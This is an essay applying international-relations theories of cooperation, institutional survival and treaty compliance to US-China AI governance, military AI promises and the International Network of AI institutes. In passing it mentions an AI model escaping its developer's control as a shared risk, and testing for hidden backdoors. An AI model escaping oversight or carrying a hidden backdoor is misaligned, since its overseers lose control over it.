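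Axelrod and Keohane put more emphasis on the expectation of future dealings in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). In economic dealings, neither side can usually eliminate the other in one move, so the victim of a betrayal can nearly always retaliate, whereas a surprise attack may destroy the means of retaliation. Some German leaders in 1914 believed that a quick victory would settle their country's security for good, so they had little reason to fear what others might do later. Banks renegotiating loans to indebted governments in the 1980s, by contrast, knew they would deal with those governments and with each other for years. A small bank that refused to reschedule a debt could expect the large banks to remember the refusal in later dealings.

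Economic policy can also change overnight, particularly in monetary affairs. Lipson's most notable example is the American break with the Bretton Woods rules in 1971, but other governments could still respond with their own policies.

Security is also harder because the steps a state takes to protect itself often look like preparations for an attack, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Few governments would see a tariff that way. In *Security Regimes* (1982), Jervis added that states cannot easily measure how much security they have or need, so a cautious state may want a margin of safety that alarms its neighbours. Even a rival that trusts the present government has to worry about the next one, because leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis noted in the earlier article. AI for defending computers raises the same suspicions, because a model that finds flaws in software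 can help a government repair its own hospitals' systems or break into another country's.

A shared fear of disaster doesn't ensure cooperation. Both superpowers wanted to avoid all-out war, but Jervis pointed out that either side could prevent it by giving way, which let the other exploit its restraint. Similarly, a government that thought one country's caution would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe could leave it to its rival to be cautious.

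### How much trust it takes to begin

These differences affect how much a state must trust its rival before it risks cooperating. Suppose A thinks B is either a reciprocator, which keeps the testing agreement as long as A does, or a cheat, which never keeps it. Each state notices cheating after one round and then stops testing permanently. Each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before (δ = 0.9).

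Against a reciprocator, keeping the agreement brings A 3 a round, worth 30 in all. Cheating from the start brings 5 once and then 1 a round, worth 14 in all. Starting to cooperate therefore gains A 16, which is *D* in the formula below. Against a cheat, A gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and then retaliates, so it loses P − S, or 1. If *p* is the probability that B is a reciprocator, A should start cooperating when

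*p* ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + *D*]

With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/17, or about 6 percent. A can start cooperating even if it thinks B will almost certainly cheat, because it risks little.

Now suppose a betrayal does serious damage, for example because B's untested model disables part of A's power grid. If S is −20 and nothing else changes, A risks losing 21 to gain 16, and the threshold rises to 21/37, or about 57 percent. B faces the same calculation, so each will cooperate only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to reciprocate.

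| Payoff to a betrayed state (S) | Trust needed if states notice cheating after one round | Trust needed if they notice after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 36% |
| −20 | 57% | 92% |

Slow detection raises the threshold in two ways. A cheater can exploit A for longer, and A gains less from cooperating with a reciprocator because A could also have cheated for longer. With four rounds of delay, *D* falls from 16 to about 6.2.

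A betrayal that nobody can respond to has a similar effect, even if the immediate damage is small. If B's first betrayal left A with 0 in every later round, A would lose 10 instead of 1, and the threshold would be 38 percent instead of 6 percent.

### Security institutions as suppliers of information

Institutionalists accept that cooperation is harder in security but argue that institutions can still be useful there. *Imperfect unions* (1999), edited by Helga Haftendorn, Keohane and Celeste Wallander, examines NATO, United Nations peacekeeping and other security institutions. In their chapter, Wallander and Keohane treat the security dilemma largely as a problem of information. An institution can help because following its rules is burdensome, which makes doing so a credible signal of peaceful intentions. Wallander and Keohane therefore think these burdens make membership useful, whereas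 realists often argue that they will lead states to avoid institutions.

In the example above, suppose A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is a reciprocator. Inspectors then visit B, and they would give a clean report on 95 percent of reciprocators and 40 percent of cheats. A clean report raises A's estimate to 61 percent, which is enough for A to start cooperating when S is −20. When S is 0, A would have started without the report. Information can therefore make more difference in security than in trade, but security inspections are also harder to arrange because they may expose secrets.

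Wallander and Keohane distinguish threats from risks. A state faces a threat when another state has the means to harm it and seems to intend to. It faces a risk when no state intends harm but mistrust could still lead to conflict. States facing a risk need an institution that includes all the states concerned, so that they can exchange information and settle disputes. States facing a threat need an alliance that excludes the adversary, which could otherwise delay or veto decisions.

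AI presents the United States and China with both risks and threats. A model that escapes its developer's control is a risk to both countries, while a plan by one to disable the other's defences with AI would be a threat. The International Network excludes China, as an alliance would, even though much of its work on measuring models deals with risks. Wallander and Keohane warn that exclusive groups can make risks worse, because they provide no transparency between the states most likely to fight each other. The US-China incident channel has the right members for managing risks but lacks the specific rules that Wallander and Keohane expect of a strong institution.

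The historical evidence for their argument is limited. Wallander and Keohane themselves call the findings in their book mixed and far from comprehensive. NATO, its best-known success, is an alliance against outsiders, so it is weak evidence about cooperation between rivals. A closer precedent is the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers restrained themselves after the Napoleonic Wars because each expected the others to do the same. Jervis counted the Concert as a security regime, but he excluded superpower relations in 1982 because he thought the superpowers' restraint directly reflected their power and interests.

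### What makes a dual-use technology hard to control

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so calling AI "dual-use" does not explain why it might be hard to control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes such technologies more precisely, by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

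If military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, inspectors checking one weapon may also learn about many others and about commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe applied these two measures to 24 technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 cases) | Agreements with little or no inspection: warships, tanks (16 cases) |
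| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with close inspection: nuclear material (6 cases) | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 (5 cases) |

Long-range rockets are the best test of the argument because their civilian and military versions became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites, while missiles stood in underground silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit their missiles.

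Other scholars credit better spy satellites or the growing equality of the two nuclear forces. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate relied on visible differences between the rockets. Probably all three changes helped, since satellites still had to photograph those differences.

Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could generally tell what Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

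Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. An inspector may have to examine a military AI system's inner workings to tell it from a civilian one, and doing so may reveal the workings of many other military and commercial systems. Hospitals, banks and armies can all run AI on similar chips, and a company can adapt a general-purpose model to military work without building a new one.

This is a forecast rather than one of their cases. They excluded technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and communications. They had a good reason, because no treaty limits these technologies, and including them would have made the theory look more successful even though states may simply have had little to gain from limits. But much military AI also only supports or improves weapons, so their data are a less direct guide to AI than to drones. Governments have also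 agreed on a treaty for at least one technology in the dead zone. They banned biological weapons in 1972, although they had no reliable way of checking compliance.

A limit on AI could also avoid the need to tell military and civilian uses apart. If two governments limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would have to know how much computing a developer used, but not what the model was for. However, the governments would give up some civilian benefits. They would still have to let inspectors into data centres that serve large parts of their economies, so integration would remain a problem.

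### Five AI issues in order of difficulty

By these arguments, states should find it harder to cooperate on AI issues where cheating is more damaging, slower to detect and harder to monitor without exposing secrets. The order below is an estimate because nobody has measured these factors.

| Issue | What a state could lose if its partner cheats | How soon it would find out | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
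| Product standards | Sales, and the cost of adapting products | Usually when companies try to sell | Voluntary standards that American and Chinese experts help to write |
| Testing methods | Effort and some know-how | When it repeats the tests | The International Network's guidance, without China |
| Incident alerts | Time to protect itself | Perhaps never | An announced US-China channel with no agreed definition of an incident |
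| Military use | Lives, or control of a crisis | Perhaps not even after an attack | Non-binding declarations and statements |
| Limits on development | Possibly its ability to respond at all | Months or years later, without inspectors | No agreement |

Cooperation is easiest on product standards because companies want to sell abroad and can see what a standard requires. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for managing AI systems in December 2023. Both the United States and China belong to the committee that wrote it.

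Testing methods and incident alerts come next because they require governments to reveal more, and an alert may also embarrass its sender. Limits on development combine the worst conditions in the example above, since a betrayed state might not notice for several rounds and by then might be unable to respond.

### Promises about military AI

Governments have made more promises about military AI than the difficulty of security cooperation might suggest. In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Governments that endorse it say they will test military AI, review whether its use is lawful, train its operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that does not work as intended. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.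 The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version omits this.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM.

| REAIM summit | Government support for its text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
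| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

All three texts were non-binding. The Hague text called for responsible use in general terms, while the Seoul text was more detailed and included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did.

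Despite China's refusal in Seoul, President Xi joined President Biden in Lima two months later in affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was important because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 without China. But neither leader had much to gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The statement also left open how far AI could shape the warnings and advice a president would rely on when deciding whether to use the weapons.

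The agreement that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 is broader, because it also covers conventional forces. Bessent said in an interview reported by AsiaOne that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. In the same answer, he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a narrower promise. An AI system that chose to shoot down a single drone would break the first promise but probably not the second.

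A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in its headline that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In his account, Bessent did not define a major action or say whether one could take place in cyberspace. That omission matters because, in the same interview, he alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models were used in cyberattacks.

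"Involved" could also mean very different things. An officer might study each target and be free to reject it, or might approve a list that a model had prepared. At 120 targets an hour, the officer would have 30 seconds for each. Both armed forces could say that a human was involved, even if the officer almost never disagreed with the model.

### Does the order match the theory?

The order matches better when judged by what governments have done. American and Chinese experts have written product standards together, while their governments have only discussed testing and announced an incident channel. The two governments have no agreement on limiting development. The match is still weak evidence for the theory, because there are only five issues, all of them broad, and someone who already knew the outcomes could have arranged the issues to fit.

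Military use is the exception, since Washington and Beijing agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, before they had announced the incident channel. Jervis anticipated such cases when he wrote that the degree of conflict matters more than the subject, and that some security issues divide states less than some economic ones do. A promise not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons is easy to make if neither government wanted that. Export controls on AI chips are an economic measure, but they divide the two governments far more, because Washington uses them to preserve a military and technological lead.

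The two statements on human control also left out verification, the hardest part of security cooperation. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a technology in the dead zone could regulate what states do with it instead of what they possess. Other states could then judge compliance by the effects, though only after the damage had been done. A promise of human control fits this advice poorly, because a missile does the same damage whether an officer or an AI model launched it. A rule against using AI agents to disable hospitals or power grids would fit better, because the victims would know that they had been attacked, even if they might not know by whom.

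## AI institutions after the United States policy change of 2025

The United States hosted the founding meeting of the International Network in San Francisco in November 2024 and served as its first chair. Two weeks earlier, American voters had elected a president who had promised to repeal the AI policy behind it. An institution can fail because its members cheat, but it can also lose the support of the government that did most to create it, which is the kind of danger Keohane wrote about in *After Hegemony*.

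### Why an institution might outlast its founder's support

Keohane thought regimes were easier to keep than to create, partly because governments cannot recover the effort of founding one by leaving it. They will usually try to change a regime they dislike before they abandon it, so regimes "tend to evolve rather than to die".

Suppose a forum costs each member 1 to found, as in the earlier example of standing forums, and 0.3 a year to maintain. If each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, a member needs a net gain of at least 0.1 a year to recover the founding cost. Governments will therefore found the forum only if it saves each of them at least 0.4 a year, but once it exists they will keep it for a saving of 0.3. Because the founding cost is sunk, the forum can survive a later fall of up to 0.1 in the yearly saving. If founding had cost only 0.1, that margin would shrink to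 0.01, and a small loss of interest could end the forum.

The Network has no treaty or secretariat, so it took little effort to set up, and it was only two months old when Donald Trump took office. Keohane expected the postwar economic regimes to last long after American dominance faded, because they had unusually dense ties among working officials. By the same reasoning, the Network should have had little inertia. But it also takes little effort to maintain, so a government that has lost interest in it gains little by leaving.

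The AI case also differs from Keohane's because he was writing about a country that was losing its dominance, while most of the leading AI developers are still American. The United States instead became less willing to lead in 2025. Keohane (2016) recalled in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* that he had also expected American "egoism" to make the country less willing to invest in leadership. A strong country that has turned against an institution may be harder for the other members to cope with than a weak one, because it can still obstruct them.

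### How often international bodies survive

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations since 1950 and classified them by what they did. About 52 percent were alive: they met at least once a year and made some progress on their mandates. About 10 percent were effectively dead. Nearly 38 percent were "zombies", which kept their offices open and met fairly regularly but achieved little. More than two in five of the organisations that were not dead were therefore zombies, so an organisation's existence is weak evidence that it is working well.

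A new name is also weak evidence of vitality. Gray found that zombie organisations often rename themselves in an attempt at renewal. Central American governments gave their integration scheme three names with few changes to its members or mandate. In Gray's data, organisations were more likely to stay alive if they could attract talented staff and let them make policy. The study covers only organisations with their own secretariats, so it applies indirectly to the Network, whose staff work for the national institutes and whose vitality depends on that of the institutes.

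Governments founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them had ceased to exist by 2015. The closures clustered around the world wars and the end of the Cold War. Security organisations were the most likely to disappear without a successor, while technical organisations and those with many members tended to last longer. In nearly half of the 218 cases, another organisation replaced or absorbed the old one, which fits Keohane's word "evolve" better than "death".

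Only 47 of the 561 organisations, about 8 percent, ended within ten years of their founding, and many of the others failed later. Most of the 561 were more formal than the Network, but the figure still suggests that the Network's survival through its first two years is weak evidence that it will last.

International organisations seldom die because a member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined 532 organisations in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk of death, but the departure of a founding member did. The departure of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the member came back. The United States is both a founder of the Network and its most powerful member, so these findings conflict on whether the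 Network would survive its departure.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have counted 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they report that governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave, and that about half of those that leave return. They found no consistent link between withdrawal and nationalism. Countries tend to leave when their preferences have moved away from the other members'. Most leave alone, but a powerful country's exit can lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed over the next five years.

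### What Washington changed in 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, as observers had expected, according to Government Technology. Three days later he signed a new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed that policy.

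In February the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. The United States government gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

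Britain wanted the statement to include more on national security and practical governance. It denied that it was following Trump, and a spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the decision "isn't about the US". The government did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The other leading AI countries did not join the refusal, and France, China and India all signed.

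On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but much of the work stayed the same. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also examine rivals' models for hidden "backdoors", oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

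Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an American advocacy group, welcomed the institute's continued core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's view fits the institute's testing work better, while Carvao's fits its international role. Because the institute helps write common methods abroad while guarding against foreign rules, it can work with the Network on measurement but would probably resist attempts to turn the results into obligations.

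In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the General Assembly held the opening meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on dealing with future disasters caused by AI.

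On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider the length of the list unprecedented but its effect on formal organisations limited. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organisations, and only a handful are on the list. A few of the listed bodies, such as the UN University, do not have states as members, so the United States had no membership to end. It kept its seats in the bodies where it has most influence, including the Security Council and the World Bank.

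The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 66 bodies, but neither the International Network nor the OECD is among them. The list includes loose groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, so the Network's informality does not explain its omission. Officials may have found the Network useful, or too small to be worth leaving. The memorandum left the State Department's review open, so the list could grow.

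Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. But by the summer the administration wanted more testing at home. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, though the order disclaims creating one. In September the United States agreed to the dialogue and incident channel with China.

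The 2026 policy is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests. The administration opposes international bodies that might tell American companies what to do. It accepts testing if it controls the tests, and it accepts talks with a rival if no third party presides over them.

### Institutions that went ahead without American support

Some AI institutions grew while Washington opposed or ignored them, including the UN's scientific panel, the UN Global Dialogue and the International AI Safety Report. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the AI summits, but India hosted the next one a year later.

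The UN bodies are in one respect better evidence for Keohane than the Network is, because governments created them after the American change of policy, so inertia cannot explain them. A major power's absence may even make agreement easier. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the pandemic treaty might not have been possible if the United States had still been taking part in the World Health Organization, though they expect the treaty to cover fewer countries as a result. Limited coverage is a more serious weakness for the UN's AI bodies. A panel can summarise the science without the United States, but other governments cannot limit the most capable models while the United States, where most of their developers are based, stays out.

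### The International Network from San Diego to Seoul

The Network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, during NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on AI research. They adopted the Network's present name, and Britain became the coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement links the Network's work to public trust, AI adoption, and new jobs. It uses the word "safety" only in the old name and never uses the word "risk".

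It is not publicly known whether Washington asked for the name change. A simpler possible reason is that Britain and the United States had by then dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, so "AI Safety Institutes" no longer described two of the network's main members. The new name would also have made it easier for American officials to defend staying. If it kept the United States in, the other members gave up little in exchange, at least if the work itself did not change.

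In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, again alongside a research conference, with companies and civil society groups present. Meeting alongside a conference suits a group with little money because many of the specialists are already in town. According to the AI Security Institute, the best-practice guidance the members completed for the meeting builds most directly on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

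Using the American text saved the members from writing their own from scratch. It also gave CAISI some of the influence over international standards that Lutnick had told it to seek. Both power and information help explain the outcome. The United States no longer coordinates the Network, but it supplied the text on which the other members converged, much as Krasner would expect of a strong state. This influence gives the United States a reason to remain a member as long as the Network writes guidance rather than rules.

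Gray (2026) has since proposed, in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, judging such cases by comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record. The paper distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The Network's record is short, but the third joint exercise, published in July 2025, is a convenient place to divide it.

| Measure | Up to July 2025 | August 2025 to November 2026 |
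|---|---|---|
| Members | Ten | The same ten |
| Meetings | San Francisco and Vancouver, among others | San Diego and Seoul, among others |
| Leading member | United States, as first chair | Britain, as coordinator |
| Joint tests | Three | A smaller one by Singapore and South Korea |
| Joint guidance | Mostly lessons from the tests | General principles, then a detailed guide for evaluators |
| Funding | National institutes' own budgets | National institutes' own budgets |
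| Known use by others | American code in the third exercise | No public case yet of a government basing a decision on the guide |

Funding is the hardest item to assess. The official accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings give no budget for the Network, and each institute pays for its own work. A British funding cut would therefore hurt the Network more than a formal American exit would, because Britain coordinates it and has led much of its testing. Members published papers around the Seoul meeting, and one from France's institute suggests that money is already a concern. It covers what evaluators should do when time, computing power and expertise are short, and advises them to begin by asking which decision a test is meant to inform.

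### Survival, narrowing or survival in name

The Network's membership and meetings support the view that it simply survived. It has the same ten member governments as before the American change of policy. Technical officials kept working together while their political superiors quarrelled over Paris, tariffs and the UN, as Keohane would have expected. The guide for evaluators is also more finished than anything the members had written before.

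But a membership list is weak evidence of participation. The United States did not take part in the third joint exercise, and the AI Security Institute names the Network's ten members without saying which of them took part in Seoul. An American document is central to the guidance, which shows that the other members found American work useful, but it does not show how much effort American staff now put into the Network.

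By Gray's test the Network is alive, because it meets at least once a year and has made progress on its stated task. It also produced its most detailed text 18 months after its most powerful member turned against global AI governance, which a body that survived in name only would have had little reason to do. The evidence against this view is the Network's new title, its lack of a budget and the absence of any known decision that depended on its work. One would expect all of these in a zombie institution, but also in a small technical group less than two years after its founding.

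However, an organisation can pass that test by narrowing its mandate until the work it already does counts as progress. Measuring AI well is easier than making it safe, and the members adopted measurement as their stated purpose just before they published their guide. Krasner's distinction between rules and principles helps describe the change. The members still test models together, but the belief that made this testing urgent, that a dangerous model in one country threatens the others, has faded from the Network's public descriptions of itself.

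The evidence best fits the view that cooperation has narrowed. Membership, meetings and publications have held up, but joint tests have become rarer, the stated purpose has changed, and the first guide omits most questions relevant to severe dangers. The main evidence against this view is that the national institutes still study those dangers. CAISI's mission includes biological and chemical weapons, and the British institute has continued to test whether leading models misbehave. The narrowing may have mainly affected what governments are willing to do and say together.

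The benefits of narrowing an organisation's work can outweigh what is lost. Gray argues that even a stagnant organisation may preserve contacts, memory and legal authority that its members can use when politics changes. The Network has contacts but no legal authority. When the US administration decided in June 2026 that it wanted to see models before their release, nine partners had been working on common methods with the same American agency for a year and a half. No public evidence shows that the administration drew on them. The Network next plans to address the testing of AI agents, where common methods are least settled and the recent accidents have been worst. The case that the Network has really survived will be much stronger if American staff help to run a joint exercise on agents. If the members produce only another general guide, it will be more plausible that the Network is a zombie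 organisation.

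## How to tell whether an institution changed behaviour

The International Network kept meeting after American policy changed, but its members may have been willing to test AI models together without it. If states build institutions to do what they already intended, cooperation and institutions will appear together even where the institutions have no effect. Scholars call this the selection problem, and it is the most general objection to neoliberal institutionalism.

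Suppose 60 careful states test 90 percent of their models and 40 careless ones test 20 percent, whether or not they sign an agreement on testing. Fifty of the careful states and five of the careless ones sign. If all states release the same number of models, members will test 84 percent of theirs and non-members 36 percent, which makes the agreement look highly effective even though no state changed its behaviour.

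### Mearsheimer's challenge and the reply

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that the strongest states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power, so institutions mirror the balance of power and have little influence of their own. He accepted that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but credited the balance of power between the two superpowers, which NATO merely reflected. He thought scholars had found very little of the evidence needed to support institutionalism, which is cooperation that fear of cheating would have prevented without an institution.

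He also argued that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others, because a richer rival can buy more weapons. Suppose a common AI test would raise A's payoff from 1 to 2 and B's from 1 to 4. A gains 1 and B gains 3, but if A counts each point B gains as half a point lost to itself, it ends up 0.5 worse off and refuses. Better monitoring would not save this deal, because A would refuse even if it knew B would not cheat.

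Keohane and Martin replied that institutions grow out of power and interests but still make a difference after scholars account for both. They asked why governments would put money and reputation into bodies that do nothing. Realists can answer that a government may want to impress its voters, as Keohane and Martin acknowledge. Keohane and Martin also argued that states worry less about relative gains when many states are involved or when everyone stands to gain a lot, and that an institution can reassure members by showing how the gains are divided. The point about numbers is of little help with AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

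During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain wanted its partners in the European Community to maintain sanctions against Argentina. Martin found that Britain won their support partly by making concessions on the Community's budget. Mearsheimer objected that Britain could have struck that bargain without the Community, and that the United States helped Britain from outside it. Keohane and Martin answered that American support came only after war had broken out, and that Japan did little and acted late. They were arguing about what would have happened if the Community had not existed, which nobody could observe.

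Keohane and Martin suggested looking for cases in which power and interests change quickly while an institution stays much the same. The American policy change of 2025 created such a case for the International Network. Researchers can also compare regions that face similar changes but have different institutions.

### Easy promises and high compliance

By the 1990s, many scholars had concluded that states usually obey treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, doubted that punishment matters so little. They imagined a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

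Governments can choose treaties that are easy to obey. Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to measure a treaty's "depth", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If developers would have tested 80 percent of their models anyway and a treaty requires 82 percent, perfect compliance is evidence of a change of at most two percentage points.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent.

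The historical evidence mostly fits the argument made by Downs and colleagues. The SALT II treaty between the superpowers reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for an accused country to block retaliation. But several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That is plausible, but it also shows how easily a scholar can rescue the argument by changing the assumption about what a state would have done without a treaty.

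The choice of baseline would matter greatly in AI. A treaty that froze training runs at their present size would look shallow compared with what developers do today. But if developers would otherwise have doubled the size of their runs within a year, the same treaty would halve the size of next year's largest run.

### Did an IMF commitment constrain governments?

The most thorough debate over selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A government that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, so an importer who owes money abroad can get the foreign currency to pay. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the Fund rarely punishes violations. Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that governments comply anyway because breaking a formal promise would damage their reputation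 with investors and traders.

In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, governments that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of years, compared with 76 percent for governments that had not. Much of that gap came from differences between the countries. After allowing for economic conditions, Simmons still found that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

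von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that the Fund usually encouraged governments to sign after they had removed their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, and the fall began about four years before they signed. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is therefore like testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. Von Stein used a statistical model that tries to allow for causes nobody has measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The estimated effect fell to about 13 points, and von Stein concluded that the promise itself had little power to constrain.

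Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that even if a treaty attracts governments already willing to comply, it can also keep them complying later, when they are tempted to break it. They added that a government may change its policy early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the earlier change. They also found technical faults in von Stein's model and attributed most of the drop in the estimate to other modelling choices, such as how it handled time.

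For their own estimate, the researchers paired governments that signed with similar governments that did not sign but had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a margin of error running from 4 to 43 points. The researchers could find good matches for only about two thirds of the signatories.

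Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody has measured. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data with a method that allows for such differences and relies less on rigid assumptions. They found that Article VIII both selected and constrained governments. The constraint was weaker than Simmons had first estimated but lasted much longer. The size of the effect is still uncertain, but this is reasonable evidence that a promise with almost no formal punishment for breaking it can change what governments do.

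### Two rules for the same oil tankers

Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) deals with selection in a simpler way. Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for the return voyage and then pump it out, along with the leftover oil. Governments tried to stop this with rules that limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and rules that required equipment, such as separate tanks for seawater, that reduced the need to discharge any.

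Tanker crews often broke the discharge limits. A captain could empty the tanks at night, far from land. Even if an aircraft spotted the slick, officials had trouble proving which ship had left it. The equipment rule worked much better, and by the early 1990s well over 90% of the tankers it covered had the required equipment. Inspectors could see the equipment in port and detain a ship that lacked it. Owners also needed certificates to insure their ships, so a shipyard had little reason to build a tanker that broke the rule.

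The comparison is persuasive because the same governments, companies and ships were subject to both rules. If owners had simply become more concerned about the sea, they should have obeyed both. The equipment rule wasn't easier to follow either, since separate tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Keohane and Martin cite the study as evidence that treaty rules had an independent influence on behaviour. However, it supports a narrower claim than institutionalism as a whole, because it shows that a rule's design matters once governments want to regulate something but doesn't explain why they wanted to.

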